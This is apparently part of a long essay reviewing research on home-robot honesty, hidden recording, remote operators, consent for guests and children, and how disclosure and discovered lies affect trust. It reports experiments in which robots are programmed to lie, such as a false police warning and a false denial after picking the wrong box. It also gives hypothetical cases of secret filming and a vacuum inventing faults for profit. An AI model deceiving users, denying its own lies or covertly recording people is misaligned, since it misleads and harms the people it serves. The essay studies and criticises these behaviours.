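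Nora might forget a reminder within minutes, so the robot's ordinary behaviour has to be honest without relying on reminders. It can speak gently and ask about John without saying that it missed her. Sharkey and Sharkey would go further and ban such robots for users like her until the makers show that the robots do people good, as drug companies must for their drugs.

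## Must a home robot reveal what it records and who controls it?

A robot that never pretends to have feelings can still mislead people about its cameras. The standard example, from *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017) by Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, is a robot that averts its eyes while a hidden camera keeps recording. A woman about to change her shirt might send the robot out of the room if it stared at her, but if it looks away, apparently out of tact, she carries on and the camera records her.

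### Honest and dishonest eyes

Kaminski and colleagues expect home robots to cause three types of privacy problem. Grossman (2018), in *Block that metaphor*, a column about a privacy law conference, explains them with examples:

- Data privacy: a smart speaker stays where its owner puts it, but a robot can move around and assemble an intimate picture of the home and everyone in it.
- Boundary management: people cannot guard against abilities they don't know about, such as heat sensors that work through walls. The averted eyes belong here.
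- Social and relational problems: people expect a robot to behave like a human, so they reveal more to it than they would if they understood it.

Kaminski and colleagues propose five principles. Designers should collect as little data as possible, state what the data is for, limit its use, and give people continuing feedback and a say in what happens. They should also practise honest anthropomorphism, meaning that a robot's human-like features should not mislead people about what it is doing.

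Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger developed this idea in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), which classifies types of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms they can cause. As Danaher summarises their view, human-like features set off human expectations automatically, so someone who sees a robot's eyes turn away does not stop to work out where its camera is. A robot may also have abilities that its face does not suggest, such as infrared vision. Leong and Selinger therefore want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from humans.

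A designer could make the averted eyes an accurate signal by switching off every camera whenever the eyes turn away. Removing the eyes would also end the false signal, but the woman would still not know about the camera, so honest anthropomorphism is only part of what she needs. In the study by Rosero and colleagues, most readers called the secretly filming housekeeper deceptive even though it had no misleading eyes.

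A robot may also lower people's guard without giving any false signal. *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, an experiment from 2012, found that older adults protected their privacy less around a mobile robot than around a camera. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the robot's body would remind people that it was monitoring them. One experiment is thin evidence, but it gives designers a reason to disclose a camera even when nothing about the robot implies that it has none.

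Grossman reports a suggestion that regulators target abuse instead of dishonesty, since laws against unfair and deceptive practices already exist. Regulators would then not have to decide what a robot's glance means. But the woman changing her shirt would object to being filmed even if the company deleted the footage unseen, and a rule against abuse might not help her until somebody misused the footage.

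### Is hidden recording a betrayal?

Companies already track people through their phones, so it is fair to ask why a robot that does so would be any worse. Danaher answers that a companion robot which hides its recording betrays its owner. His argument has four steps:

1. Friends and relatives owe each other loyalty because theirs is a thick relation, in Margalit's sense, built on a shared history and a sense of belonging. In a thin relation, such as a purchase, a contract settles most of what the parties owe each other.
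2. Betrayal gives someone good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant. Typically the betrayer keeps up the signs of closeness while acting against her with a third party, as in an affair.
3. Some robots belong in thick relations, because companies sell them as companions or because they build up a shared history with their owners.
4. If such a robot conceals what it does and this harms her interests, it betrays her. Reasons that might excuse secrecy in a thin relation then carry less weight.

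The third step seems to require that a robot can have a real relationship with someone, and Danaher accepts this. He admits that Margalit might reserve thick relations for humans, but answers with ethical behaviourism, his view that consistent behaviour is the best evidence of feeling. He adds that anyone who thinks all relationships with robots are fake cannot easily explain why a robot's betrayal is so wrong.

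I think this concedes too much. A man who marries a widow for her money may never have loved her, but she can still say he betrayed her, because he invited her trust and used it against her. A company that sells a robot as a friend also invites trust, whether or not the robot can be a friend. Danaher could reply that the man was at least capable of being a real husband. That may mean the company is the betrayer and the robot only its instrument, but the owner has no less reason to complain. So people who reject ethical behaviourism can still use the argument if they direct it at the company.

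A more serious weakness is that the argument protects few people. Danaher classes people's relations with self-driving cars and robot baristas as thin, and their relations with most vacuum cleaners are probably thin too, although a vacuum may see its owner's bedroom every day. Guests are even worse off. Danaher expects people to want their robots to deceive outsiders for them occasionally, as a father might cover up his son's vandalism. A robot could therefore secretly film its owner's guests for her and still be completely loyal to her.

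### A duty like a lawyer's

Danaher also considers treating robots, or the companies behind them, as fiduciaries. A fiduciary must put another person's interests first in the matters entrusted to him, as a lawyer does for a client or a trustee for a beneficiary. A lawyer owes his client loyalty, even without affection or shared history, because she depends on him in matters where he knows more and can act for her.

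A robot's maker is in a similar position, because it knows what the cameras capture and where the footage goes, while the owner usually cannot find out for herself. This argument does not depend on any view about friendship between people and robots. If the maker had a fiduciary duty, it could not secretly help an insurer use footage from the owner's kitchen to set her premiums. It would also have to tell her about any deal that gave it an incentive to do so.

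Danaher has two reservations about relying on fiduciary duties. The first is that it overlooks the benefits of welcoming robots into thick relations. This objection is weak, because a person's lawyer can also be her friend. The second is that fiduciary duties currently cover only a narrow range of professional relationships, so lawmakers would have to extend them. This objection is harder to answer, because a trustee's duties might be excessive for a company that makes cheap vacuums.

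In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) draw a less demanding comparison, with bars. Canadian law requires a bar to take steps to keep its customers safe because it profits from selling them alcohol, which lowers their inhibitions. Berzuk and colleagues argue that companies profiting from robots that lower people's guard should likewise be accountable in proportion to the risk they create.

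None of this gives guests much protection, because a lawyer's loyalty is to his client. A better model for them is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a British case that Berzuk and colleagues also discuss, about a woman who drank ginger beer from a bottle containing a decomposed snail. A friend had bought her the drink, so she had no contract to rely on, but the court decided that the manufacturer still owed her reasonable care. Whatever the law says about robots, the same moral reasoning applies to guests, because they have not bought the robot or agreed to its terms, and its maker can easily foresee that they will walk in front of its cameras.

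### What companies have told people

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that private images taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba robot vacuum had leaked online. The robots took the images inside people's homes in 2020. iRobot sent them to Scale AI, whose contract workers label pictures for training AI, and workers in Venezuela posted some of them in closed online groups. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child.

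iRobot said that these were modified vacuums that it never sold to consumers. The people who had them were employees or paid collectors who had signed agreements to send it video. Each vacuum had a green sticker warning that it was recording, and iRobot left it to the testers to keep children and anything sensitive out of view. In January 2023, the magazine reported that several testers felt misled about what would happen to their data.

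The company disclosed the camera in advance to whoever signed the agreement, and it used a sticker to inform anyone who could read it from above, which excluded young children. The testers could not see that strangers on another continent were looking at the pictures one by one. The vacuum gave no false signal, but a person who agrees to send video to a company may imagine a computer processing it, and a sticker about recording does not correct that assumption.

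The American company 1X is open about relying on human operators for its humanoid robot, NEO. It began taking pre-orders in late October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that when the Wall Street Journal tested NEO for a day that month, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything the robot did.

NEO is meant to work on its own by default, but 1X offers help with chores it has not learned. smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how this works:

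- The owner books a session with an "expert", a 1X employee in the United States, and then lets the expert in with a voice command or through an app.
- While the expert is connected, the rings of light on NEO's ears change colour.
- The expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about the height of an adult's eyes.
- 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and the owner can mark rooms that NEO must not enter.
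- 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, speaks of a social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 provide data from their homes to improve it. But 1X says that sharing data is optional.

The owner therefore learns when a person will be watching and has to give that person access. Tesla was much less open at a company event in October 2024, where its Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. People were controlling some of what the robots did, but Elon Musk did not mention this on stage.

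1X's safeguards still leave gaps. As smartmania.cz points out, blurring faces does not hide the letters on the table, and barring NEO from the bathroom means it cannot clean there. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the operator can hear as well as see, so a guest with a blurred face may still be recognisable by her voice or by what she says. The coloured ears don't inform people who don't know what the colour means, and a first-time visitor probably doesn't. The owner, as well as 1X employees, can control NEO from anywhere in the world with a headset and the app. If the owner has a teenage daughter, she may have even more reason to want a signal when her father is the one watching.

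It is unclear whether 1X has delivered any NEOs to customers. SlashGear reported that US deliveries were due to begin in 2026. According to smartmania.cz, a factory in California is already producing the robots, but buyers outside the United States must wait until at least 2027. In late October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* described NEO as on sale but still dependent on an operator in a headset. 1X's policy is therefore best read as promises that few households, if any, have been able to test.

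Børnich expects NEO to do most tasks by itself before long, though not very well at first. As this happens, operators will connect less often, and the people at home will be less likely to expect them. The signal will then matter more, because a family that has spent months with an autonomous robot may not think to look at its ears.

Tau Robotics' cleaning robots worked under remote supervision in San Francisco in 2026, but "supervised" could mean that someone watches the whole time or looks only when the robot gets stuck. A customer might accept the second arrangement and refuse the first, so the company should say which it means. If the robot comes for a single visit, the person who opens the door may not have made the booking, and so would not see an explanation in the booking app.

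### Does telling people amount to consent?

Most people have never lived with a social robot, so they may not know what to ask about one. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Americans in March and April 2024 for *Is it always watching?* All of the participants owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot, and about half had never heard of social robots. The researchers described a robot that combined the features of five products on sale, including face recognition, voice recognition and mapping of the home. To make it seem real, they said they were helping a company collect opinions about it. They told the participants the truth afterwards and offered to delete their data, but none of them asked for this.

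About half the participants worried about the robot recording audio and video. Some wanted a light or sound to show when it was collecting data, and a few wanted to cover the sensors or turn them off with a physical switch. Most wanted privacy information on the box or online, while a few wanted the robot itself to provide it.

Most participants had little or no concern about a robot bought for themselves, but most were concerned when they imagined one for a child. Only a few mentioned bystanders. One said he would be comfortable with a robot but that it might make his roommate uncomfortable. This suggests that a company that asks only buyers what they want will learn too little about what bystanders want. The sample was small, though, and the participants were only imagining life with a robot.

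Some had also given up on privacy. One called data collection terrifying but regarded it as part of a "social contract" with technology companies, the phrase smartmania.cz attributes to Børnich. If people click "agree" because they think companies will take their data anyway, their agreement is very little evidence of what they want. Another participant was comfortable with medical uses as long as the robot complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. But HIPAA covers a home robot only if an organization such as a healthcare provider or insurer supplies it.

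Berzuk and colleagues argue that people give informed consent only if they understand the information they are given and are free to decide. For example, a patient might agree to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. "Expert Mode", 1X's name for remote operation, could mislead in the same way. The phrase is accurate, but an owner may not realise from it that a stranger will be looking around her home.

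Understanding may not be enough either, because people respond to robots socially even when they know better. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could stop a dull task whenever they liked. A robot urged them to continue, and nearly half obeyed, despite protesting repeatedly. Contracts also restrict people's freedom. The parents of an autistic child who benefits from a robot may feel they have to accept whatever terms come with it, since they would otherwise have to do without it.

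They conclude that a warning label cannot shift the whole burden to the buyer. In their view, every social robot gives people some false impressions, so designers should be as open as possible about this and prevent any false impressions that matter to the decision to consent. The rule is sensible even if not all social robots deceive. A robot might reasonably have a cheerful voice that reflects no mood, but it should not use that voice to describe a live video feed as "a little help from a friend".

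Their argument seems stronger for persuasion than for recording. Knowing that a robot's sad face is a program may not stop it from affecting someone, but most adults can understand "a person in California can see this room" and act on it. However, they forget. Someone who signed a contract in March will not be thinking about it when she walks through the living room in a towel in June, so she needs a reminder about the operator at such moments.

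People can also wrongly think that a robot is watching. Danaher considers this mistake less serious than hidden recording because, as Berzuk and colleagues explain his reasoning, it merely makes people more cautious. They object that it can also make people trust a robot too much. For example, a father who believes that a robot's painted eyes are following his toddler may leave the room. A robot should therefore make clear when it cannot see, as well as when it can.

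### An operator, a guest and a child

Suppose Ruth owns a humanoid robot and has booked an operator, Sam, for four o'clock on Saturday to clear up after lunch. Her friend Tom and his six-year-old daughter, Ella, are still there when Sam is about to take control of the robot.

| Person | What they need to know | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Who employs the operators, what they can see and hear, what the company keeps and who else may look at it | Before she buys the robot | A short summary at the front of the contract |
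| Ruth | That Sam is about to connect, and for how long | Shortly before the session | The app, which also asks whether anyone else is at home |
| Tom | That a person is taking over and can see and hear the room, and that he may object | Before Sam connects | Speech, then a light that stays on |
| Ella | That a man is looking through the robot's eyes and can hear her | After Tom agrees, before Sam connects | Simple speech, repeated by Tom |
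| Ruth | When Sam connected and left, which rooms he saw and what the company kept | After the session | A record in the app |

Ruth can decide in advance, so she can read a contract and use an app. The summary should cover both the operators and the people who later label the footage, since the labelers leaked the Roomba pictures.

Tom has signed nothing and does not have the app. Ruth ought to tell him, as she would if a plumber were about to come in, but she may forget, so the robot should tell him too. It would be clearest if Sam spoke through the robot in his own voice before switching on the video: "Hello, I'm Sam, and I work for the company that makes this robot. Can I come in?" If the robot announces "Expert Mode" in its usual voice, Tom may think it has changed a setting. Berzuk and colleagues note that contract law presumes people know whom they are dealing with when they meet face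 to face, but Tom cannot tell by looking at the robot that he is dealing with Sam.

Tom also needs a way to refuse without giving up much. If his only option is to go home, his agreement means about as much as a signature on a take-it-or-leave-it contract. Ruth could postpone the session, or Sam could work in the kitchen with the door closed.

Ella is too young to consent, so Tom has to give permission for her. One father in the study by Bell and colleagues wanted a robot to ask for his authorisation before it used his child's image, but a robot that sent this request to its owner's phone would ask Ruth, who is not Ella's parent. Ella should still be told about Sam, because she might tell the robot a secret without knowing that an adult was listening. Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that children tell robots secrets they would not share with an adult.

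If Ruth's brother arrives at half past four, he will have missed the announcement and may not know what the light means. The robot should detect his arrival, which a simple motion sensor can do, and tell him. If Tom goes out and leaves Ella alone with the robot, Sam should stop and ask for an adult. But if Sam sees her reaching for a hot pan, he should move the pan first and explain afterwards.

### The limits of candour

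A robot that records a lot about a household can also disclose too much. Tom is entitled to know that Sam can see him, but not who else has visited Ruth or what pills she takes. Ruth should receive a record of the session, but not a transcript of what Tom said to Ella while Ruth was out of the room. Sam also has some claim to privacy, so Ruth needs only his first name and a staff number, as long as the company keeps a record that lets her complain about him.

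Security is another reason to withhold details. A robot should not tell a stranger at the door that nobody will be home until Monday, or which corner of the garden its camera misses. But security does not justify concealing that the robot has a camera. A landlord who worries about burglars can put up a notice that the robot records video, which may deter some of them.

Disclosure is hardest to require when it would defeat the purpose of recording. A woman who suspects that a carer is hitting her mother, for example, might want the robot to film him secretly. Danaher accepts that deception can sometimes serve a greater good, and protecting a frail person from violence is a much better reason for it than marketing. But the daughter should have to make that decision herself and answer for it, and secret filming should not become a standard setting in the app. Her mother's privacy is also at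 stake, because the camera would film her while the carer washes her.

Too many notices can be almost as bad as none. If a robot announces its camera every time it enters a room, people will stop listening within days and may miss the announcement that a person has taken control of it. Bell and colleagues describe "privacy fatigue", the weariness of people who feel they cannot control their information, and suggest a robot could ease it by putting the settings for the whole home in one place. This might help Ruth but not Tom, who cannot use her settings.

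A better rule is for the robot to speak only when someone elsewhere takes control, it starts to keep recordings, or a new person comes into view, because people might want to act on those changes. A light can show the rest if it means the same thing on every robot, so that guests only have to learn it once. A separate problem is whether anyone can check that the camera is off when the light is off.

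The maker can also reduce the number of notices by having the robot record less. If a vacuum navigates with bump sensors and keeps no pictures, its maker has very little to disclose, and nobody needs to warn guests about it.

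## How do disclosure and discovered deception change trust over time?

Ruth might learn about her robot's cameras and remote operators from its maker before she buys it, or from a newspaper a year later. If the maker tells her, she may trust it less because of what she learns, or more because it was frank. If she reads it in the newspaper, she will also wonder what else the maker has kept from her. Researchers have studied both disclosure and discovered deception, but mostly in single sessions.

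### Trust in skill and trust in honesty

Ruth may trust her robot to wash a wine glass and still doubt that it would tell her if it broke one. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) traces these two kinds of trust to separate fields of research. Automation researchers assumed that machines have no motives and asked only whether they worked, while researchers studying trust between humans asked whether one person would take advantage of another. The review adopts a scheme that includes both performance trust, the belief that a robot is reliable and capable, and moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical.

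Other researchers divide trust into three parts. Esterwood and Robert distinguish a robot's ability, its benevolence (whether it cares about the person's interests) and its integrity, which they equate with honesty. Esposito, Rossi and colleagues (2024) use a framework of reliability, honesty and emotional trust, meaning confidence that someone won't hurt you emotionally. Under that framework, a care robot that tells Nora her dead husband is on his way might keep her emotional trust while giving her good reason to doubt its honesty.

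Two robots can be equally accurate without being equally honest. Suppose each robot reports on a back door for 100 nights and is wrong twice. The first robot's errors are random. The second is wrong only on the two nights when a true report would have revealed a fault that its maker had to repair for free, so it misleads its owner whenever the truth would cost its maker money.

The two kinds of trust should also recover differently. If the robot breaks a glass, Ruth can regain trust by watching it wash the next fifty safely. If it lies about the glass, fifty plausible reports should reassure her less, because a more careful liar would produce the same reports. In practice, people may react quite differently.

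### More trust and better trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable and honest the robot is. Rezaei Khavas calls it misuse when people trust a robot too much and accept whatever it does, and disuse when they trust it too little and reject a robot that could have helped them. A daughter who never checks her mother's pillbox because the robot says it is in order may be misusing the robot. An owner who gets up every night to check a door the robot has already checked correctly is getting little use from the robot.

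Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a similar idea, justified trust, in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*. A robot earns this trust by having the abilities people expect and by giving them enough information to understand its behaviour. They suggest that first-hand experience can help people correct their expectations. This seems right for skills that owners can observe, such as vacuuming, but experience teaches them much less about where the robot sends its recordings.

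*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) used a computer model to explore how far trust and performance can diverge. The simulated team with an unreliable robot succeeded at only 33.4% of its tasks but had the highest trust score of any scenario, 73.2. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust score, 38.2. No real people took part, so the result shows only that the model's assumptions can produce this divergence. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a high trust score as an achievement in itself. Any increase in trust benefits a maker that wants to sell robots, but it benefits an owner only if the robot deserves it.

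### Explaining what the robot is doing

*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire on how transparent a robot seems, which was tested in two online experiments. In the first, 322 people each saw one of eight illustrated versions of a robot heading for its charging station. The versions differed in how well the robot explained its behaviour, how clearly its movement showed its goal (legibility) and how closely its movement matched what someone would expect (predictability).

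Explanations and legible movement increased both performance trust and moral trust. Predictability increased performance trust but had no significant effect on moral trust. This makes sense because a robot can be predictable and still deceive people, for example by secretly filming the bedroom at nine every evening. Explanations and legible movement reveal something about the robot's purpose, which people need to know to judge whether it is sincere.

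In the second experiment, 901 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Pepper behaving either more or less transparently. Greater transparency raised performance trust (d = 0.73) about twice as much as moral trust (d = 0.38). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Moral trust varied more with the participants' language than with the robot's transparency. Italian speakers rated Pepper much higher on moral trust than English speakers (d = 1.17) or German speakers (d = 1.23) did, though the translated questions may account for some of this.

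These experiments tested only harmless disclosures, such as a robot saying that it was going to recharge. Ruth's trust might fall if her robot said it was slowing down so that a stranger could look round the room. The participants also couldn't check whether the explanations were true. Mazzola and colleagues warn that a large language model's explanations can be convincing but misrepresent how the system reached its decision. If false explanations increase moral trust as much as true ones do, a deceptive robot could gain trust by explaining its actions.

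### Admitting limits and faults

In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a robot says in advance what it cannot do. They recruited 120 people to order food from ARI, a 1.6-metre humanoid robot waiter, in a laboratory kitchen. With some participants, the robot apologised for misunderstandings and carried on. With others, it explained each misunderstanding by saying what it had heard and what it had expected to hear. It warned the rest at the start that it was a robot, might not understand everything and worked best if they followed its questions.

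The team analysed answers from 113 people. Those who received the warning enjoyed the conversation more than those who got only apologies (3.93 versus 3.34 out of 5) and were more willing to use the robot again (4.00 versus 3.48 out of 5). Their performance trust was slightly higher (4.83 versus 4.59 out of 7), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Explaining misunderstandings afterwards made no significant difference compared with only apologising.

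So a robot can admit its limits without any obvious loss of trust in its performance. Reimann and colleagues did not ask whether people found it more honest. They also can't say much about how trust developed, because although each person had three conversations with the robot, the team tested its hypotheses on ratings given after the first. By the end, people would already have known the questions.

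It also seems to help if a robot speaks early about a fault, meaning something that has gone wrong on a particular occasion rather than a limit that always applies. Reimann and colleagues cite an experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues in which people found a robot more trustworthy and more intelligent when it explained failures proactively instead of reactively. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites another, in which a robot led people out of a building during a simulated emergency. Fewer people followed it when it tried to repair their trust after an error than when it did so during the error. An explanation that comes after the damage may sound like an excuse. This favours a home robot saying "My lock sensor isn't working, so please check the door" before the owner goes to bed, even if the warning makes her sleep worse.

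### Being told and being asked

A robot can tell people what it knows about them without giving them control over that information. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2025) reports an online experiment with 200 people that separated information from control. Each participant watched four videos of about two minutes each, in random order, and imagined being the person coached. A robot, shown as a floating figure on a screen, had access to that person's activity tracker and told a human coach what it had inferred. Some inferences were innocuous, such as a bike ride or a run, but the robot also inferred intimate activity from a raised heart rate and a calendar entry for "date night".

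In two videos the robot first explained these inferences to the person, and in the other two it named only the types of data it had collected. In two of the four, it also asked permission to share the information. Finally, the videos differed in whether the robot then spoke to the coach unprompted or only when the coach asked.

| Before the session | During the session | Privacy rating (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
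|---|---|---|---|
| Named the data, asked no permission | Spoke on its own initiative | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Explained its inferences, asked no permission | Spoke when asked | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| Named the data, asked permission | Spoke when asked | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Explained its inferences, asked permission | Spoke on its own initiative | 4.75 | 4.81 |

(The privacy rating measures how appropriately people thought the robot handled personal information.)

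People trusted the robot more when it explained little but asked permission than when it explained its inferences and shared them without asking. Trust ratings averaged 0.6 points higher for the two videos with a permission request than for the two without. The person in both permission videos let the robot share everything, so the difference came from the request rather than from a refusal.

The effect of explaining is harder to judge. Trust was higher when the robot both asked permission and explained its inferences (4.81) than when it only asked permission (4.46), a statistically significant difference. But in the video with explanations, the robot also spoke on its own initiative, so Nilgar and colleagues cannot tell which change was responsible. Their trust questionnaire also mixed reliability with trustworthiness, so it is unclear whether asking permission made the robot seem more honest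 or just better at its job.

The result supports giving guests like Tom a real chance to refuse before an operator connects, since a coloured light only informs them. It could also tempt a manufacturer to add a permission request that has no effect. If the robot keeps recording after Tom says no, the request has increased his trust in a robot that now deserves it less.

### Admitting to being a machine

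Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, found that telling people their partner is a machine can reduce cooperation. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted not to. Their partner was either a human or a computer program, and the researchers either told them truthfully which it was or told them the opposite.

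When people thought they were playing with a human, the programs were better than humans at getting them to cooperate. This advantage disappeared when participants knew the partner was a program. They did not get over their bias during the game, even though the program kept showing that it was willing to cooperate. In this case, disclosure made trust less well calibrated, because people trusted the program less than its behavior justified.

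Later work suggests that people may not have doubted the machine. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus and colleagues found that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human but were less willing to cooperate in return. Disclosure may therefore reduce people's sense of obligation to a machine more than their trust in it. This would matter little for a robot vacuum, which doesn't need its owner to be fair to it, but could matter more for a robot exercise coach that relies on people feeling bad about letting it down.

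Both experiments used software that people could mistake for a human. Few people would mistake a humanoid on wheels for a person, so it loses nothing by saying that it is a robot. They would be more surprised to learn that a human was operating it remotely. Learning this might make Ruth more confident that the robot can handle her crockery but less willing to have it in the bedroom, and a single trust score could hide both changes.

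### When a robot's lie comes out

In *Lying About Lying*, Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) tested what a robot should say after a lie. They had 341 people online and 20 in person take part in a simulated drive to rush a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant warned that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised the driver to keep to the speed limit. On arrival, the driver learned that there had been no police. The robot then either announced the arrival without apologising or said only that it was sorry. In other versions, it admitted the deception and apologised, did so in more emotional language, or apologised and explained that it had lied to keep an upset driver from speeding. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after the drive.

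None of the robot's answers fully restored trust. A plain "I'm sorry", which did not admit to lying, was the most effective overall. Among people whom the robot told about the deception, explaining why it had lied worked best.

The bare apology probably did well because many people assumed the robot had made a mistake. They knew its warning was false but not that it had lied, and the apology did not correct this. "I'm sorry" can therefore be a palter, misleading people without stating anything false. If the robot's designers had chosen this apology because it scored well, they would have been covering up one deception with another.

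That makes the trust score a poor guide to what a robot should say. A driver who learns of the lie has reason to trust the next warning less, so some of the lost trust may be justified. The explanation is more useful to her because she learns from it that the robot might lie again when it thinks she is upset and about to do something dangerous. She can then ask its maker to change that policy, or decide to accept it.

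The robot in this study also lied to protect the driver, and it admitted the lie within minutes. If an owner found out that her vacuum had invented allergens to sell cartridges, she would know that it lies for money, and no explanation would make that more acceptable. She would probably be less forgiving, but this experiment cannot confirm that.

### Apologies, denials and third chances

There is more research on how robots recover from mistakes than on how they recover from lies. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, define trust repair as an effort to restore trust after a real or perceived violation, and list four usual forms: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. In one of their experiments, 164 people worked with a robot in a virtual environment, checking its work as it loaded boxes onto a conveyor belt. The robot deliberately picked some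 wrong boxes. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* gives examples of what it said next:

- Apology: "I'm sorry I got the wrong box."
- Denial: "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong."
- Explanation: "I see that was the wrong serial number."

The denial is false because the robot had picked the wrong box. If its records showed this, the denial is also a lie by the standard definition. An experiment that shows such a denial is effective therefore shows that a lie can win back trust. That finding may be useful, but a home robot should not lie to regain trust.

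Research on people suggests that denials are most tempting after an accusation of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues (2004) asked people to judge an accountant who had filed a client's taxes wrongly, either because she did not know the rules or on purpose. An apology repaired trust better after the failure of competence, but a denial repaired it better after the accusation of dishonesty. People seem to treat a mistake as something that could happen to anyone, but regard one admitted act of dishonesty as evidence of character. *I Don't Believe You* (2019) applied this distinction to robots in a competitive game in which a robot broke people's trust and then tried to repair it.

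If the pattern holds for robots, a maker whose robot has lied has an incentive to have it deny the lie. That incentive depends on how likely the truth is to come out later, because the denial may then fail badly. The maker has much less to gain from a denial if outsiders can read the robot's logs.

Experiments on robot apologies have given conflicting results. Natarajan and colleagues found that an apology for bad advice was as effective as an explanation at repairing trust, and Kohn and colleagues found that apologies worked better than denials after a robot behaved unsafely. But other researchers found no benefit, and in one experiment an apology lowered trust further.

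One reason may be that an apology restores only part of the lost trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a laboratory study in which a robot delivered items and gathered information. The study measured each person's trust five times: at the start, after the robot succeeded, after a planned failure, after an apology, and after a short period of reflection. The apology, which came with facial expressions, restored some trust, but it improved people's view of the robot's communication more than their view of its competence. That is reasonable, since apologizing doesn't make a robot better at its job.

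The recovery lasted better in some age groups than in others. Participants aged 18 to 24 reacted strongly to both success and failure, and soon lost the trust that the apology had restored. Those aged 25 to 30 kept more of it. People over 30 gained less trust after a success and lost some after the failure, but changed little during the reflection. The participants were students and the whole sequence took place in a laboratory, so the age differences need confirmation. But even this short study showed that trust measured straight after an apology can overstate the apology's effect.

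In most homes, a robot will fail more than once. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) summarises a series of experiments in which no repair strategy fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity after three violations of trust. One experiment compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises after the first, second and third violations, and found that these repairs significantly affected trust only after the second.

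*When Robots Say No* raises the objection that the robot kept failing, so people may not have had time to recover between violations. A vacuum that gets stuck in January, March and June works well for months in between, so its owner might forgive it more easily than participants who saw three failures in quick succession. But she may also remember the apology from January when she hears the same one in June.

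### What the research on robot deception has covered

*Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) systematically reviews 16 human-robot interaction (HRI) experiments on how people react when a robot deceives them. In some, the deception eroded trust, while in others it improved engagement or performance under certain conditions. In a later experiment with a Turkish ice cream robot, people enjoyed the robot's tricks but trusted it less.

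For their review, Esposito and colleagues searched two databases in January and March 2024 for work that used the words "deception" and "robot" or "robotic". They kept only experiments in which researchers had deliberately programmed a robot to deceive, described its behaviour as deceptive and measured the reactions of the people it deceived. These criteria exclude studies like the one by Rosero and colleagues, whose participants only read about robots deceiving someone else. The exclusion makes the evidence more direct, because a person who was fooled has lost something that a reader has not. But the search could miss relevant work that used other terms. For example, researchers might have studied a hidden camera as a privacy problem or a robot's false denial as trust repair.

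Esposito and colleagues describe increased trust as the main benefit of deceiving people for their own good. This is an odd benefit from the point of view of honesty, because if a robot's lie makes someone trust it more, her trust moves further from what the robot deserves. The lie may still do her good, for instance by keeping her at her rehabilitation exercises, but then the benefit is the exercise. The extra trust is a risk, because she may rely on it when the robot tells her about her medication. Esposito and colleagues acknowledge this danger, warning that badly calibrated trust can turn into overtrust and that older people may come to depend too much on robots.

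### From one session to months at home

Most of these experiments measured trust within an hour or so of the first meeting. Rezaei Khavas notes that researchers usually hand out a questionnaire at the end, which captures trust at only one moment, though it keeps changing. People may also give the answers they think the researchers want, and they tend to report more trust in imagined situations than they would show if they had something to lose. Researchers can watch what people do instead, but then they must decide which behaviour counts as trust, since an owner might stop checking the back door because she trusts her robot or because she bought a better lock.

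Homes also differ from laboratories in ways that affect trust. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, point out that everyday details such as clutter, noise and visitors shape how people use robots, often contrary to what laboratory work would suggest. Private homes rarely have anyone on hand to fix a robot, and relatives often set it up. An older woman may therefore trust the robot largely because she trusts the son who installed it, and she may blame him if it deceives her.

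Over time, many small gains in trust can also outweigh an occasional larger loss. Suppose that each good day adds one point of trust and each failure takes away three. A robot that fails one day in ten still gains six points every ten days. In Kalluri's simulation, a single failure similarly reduced trust more than a single success raised it, but people had no net loss of trust while the robots kept working to repair it.

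A discovered lie may not fit this arithmetic, because it also casts doubt on the earlier good days. If a vacuum has reported a clean floor on 90 days and its owner learns that it made up some of those reports, she no longer knows how many of the 90 were good. A longer deception leaves her with more reports to doubt, so months of concealment could make the eventual loss of trust larger. An honest mistake, by contrast, might be easier to forgive after months of honest work.

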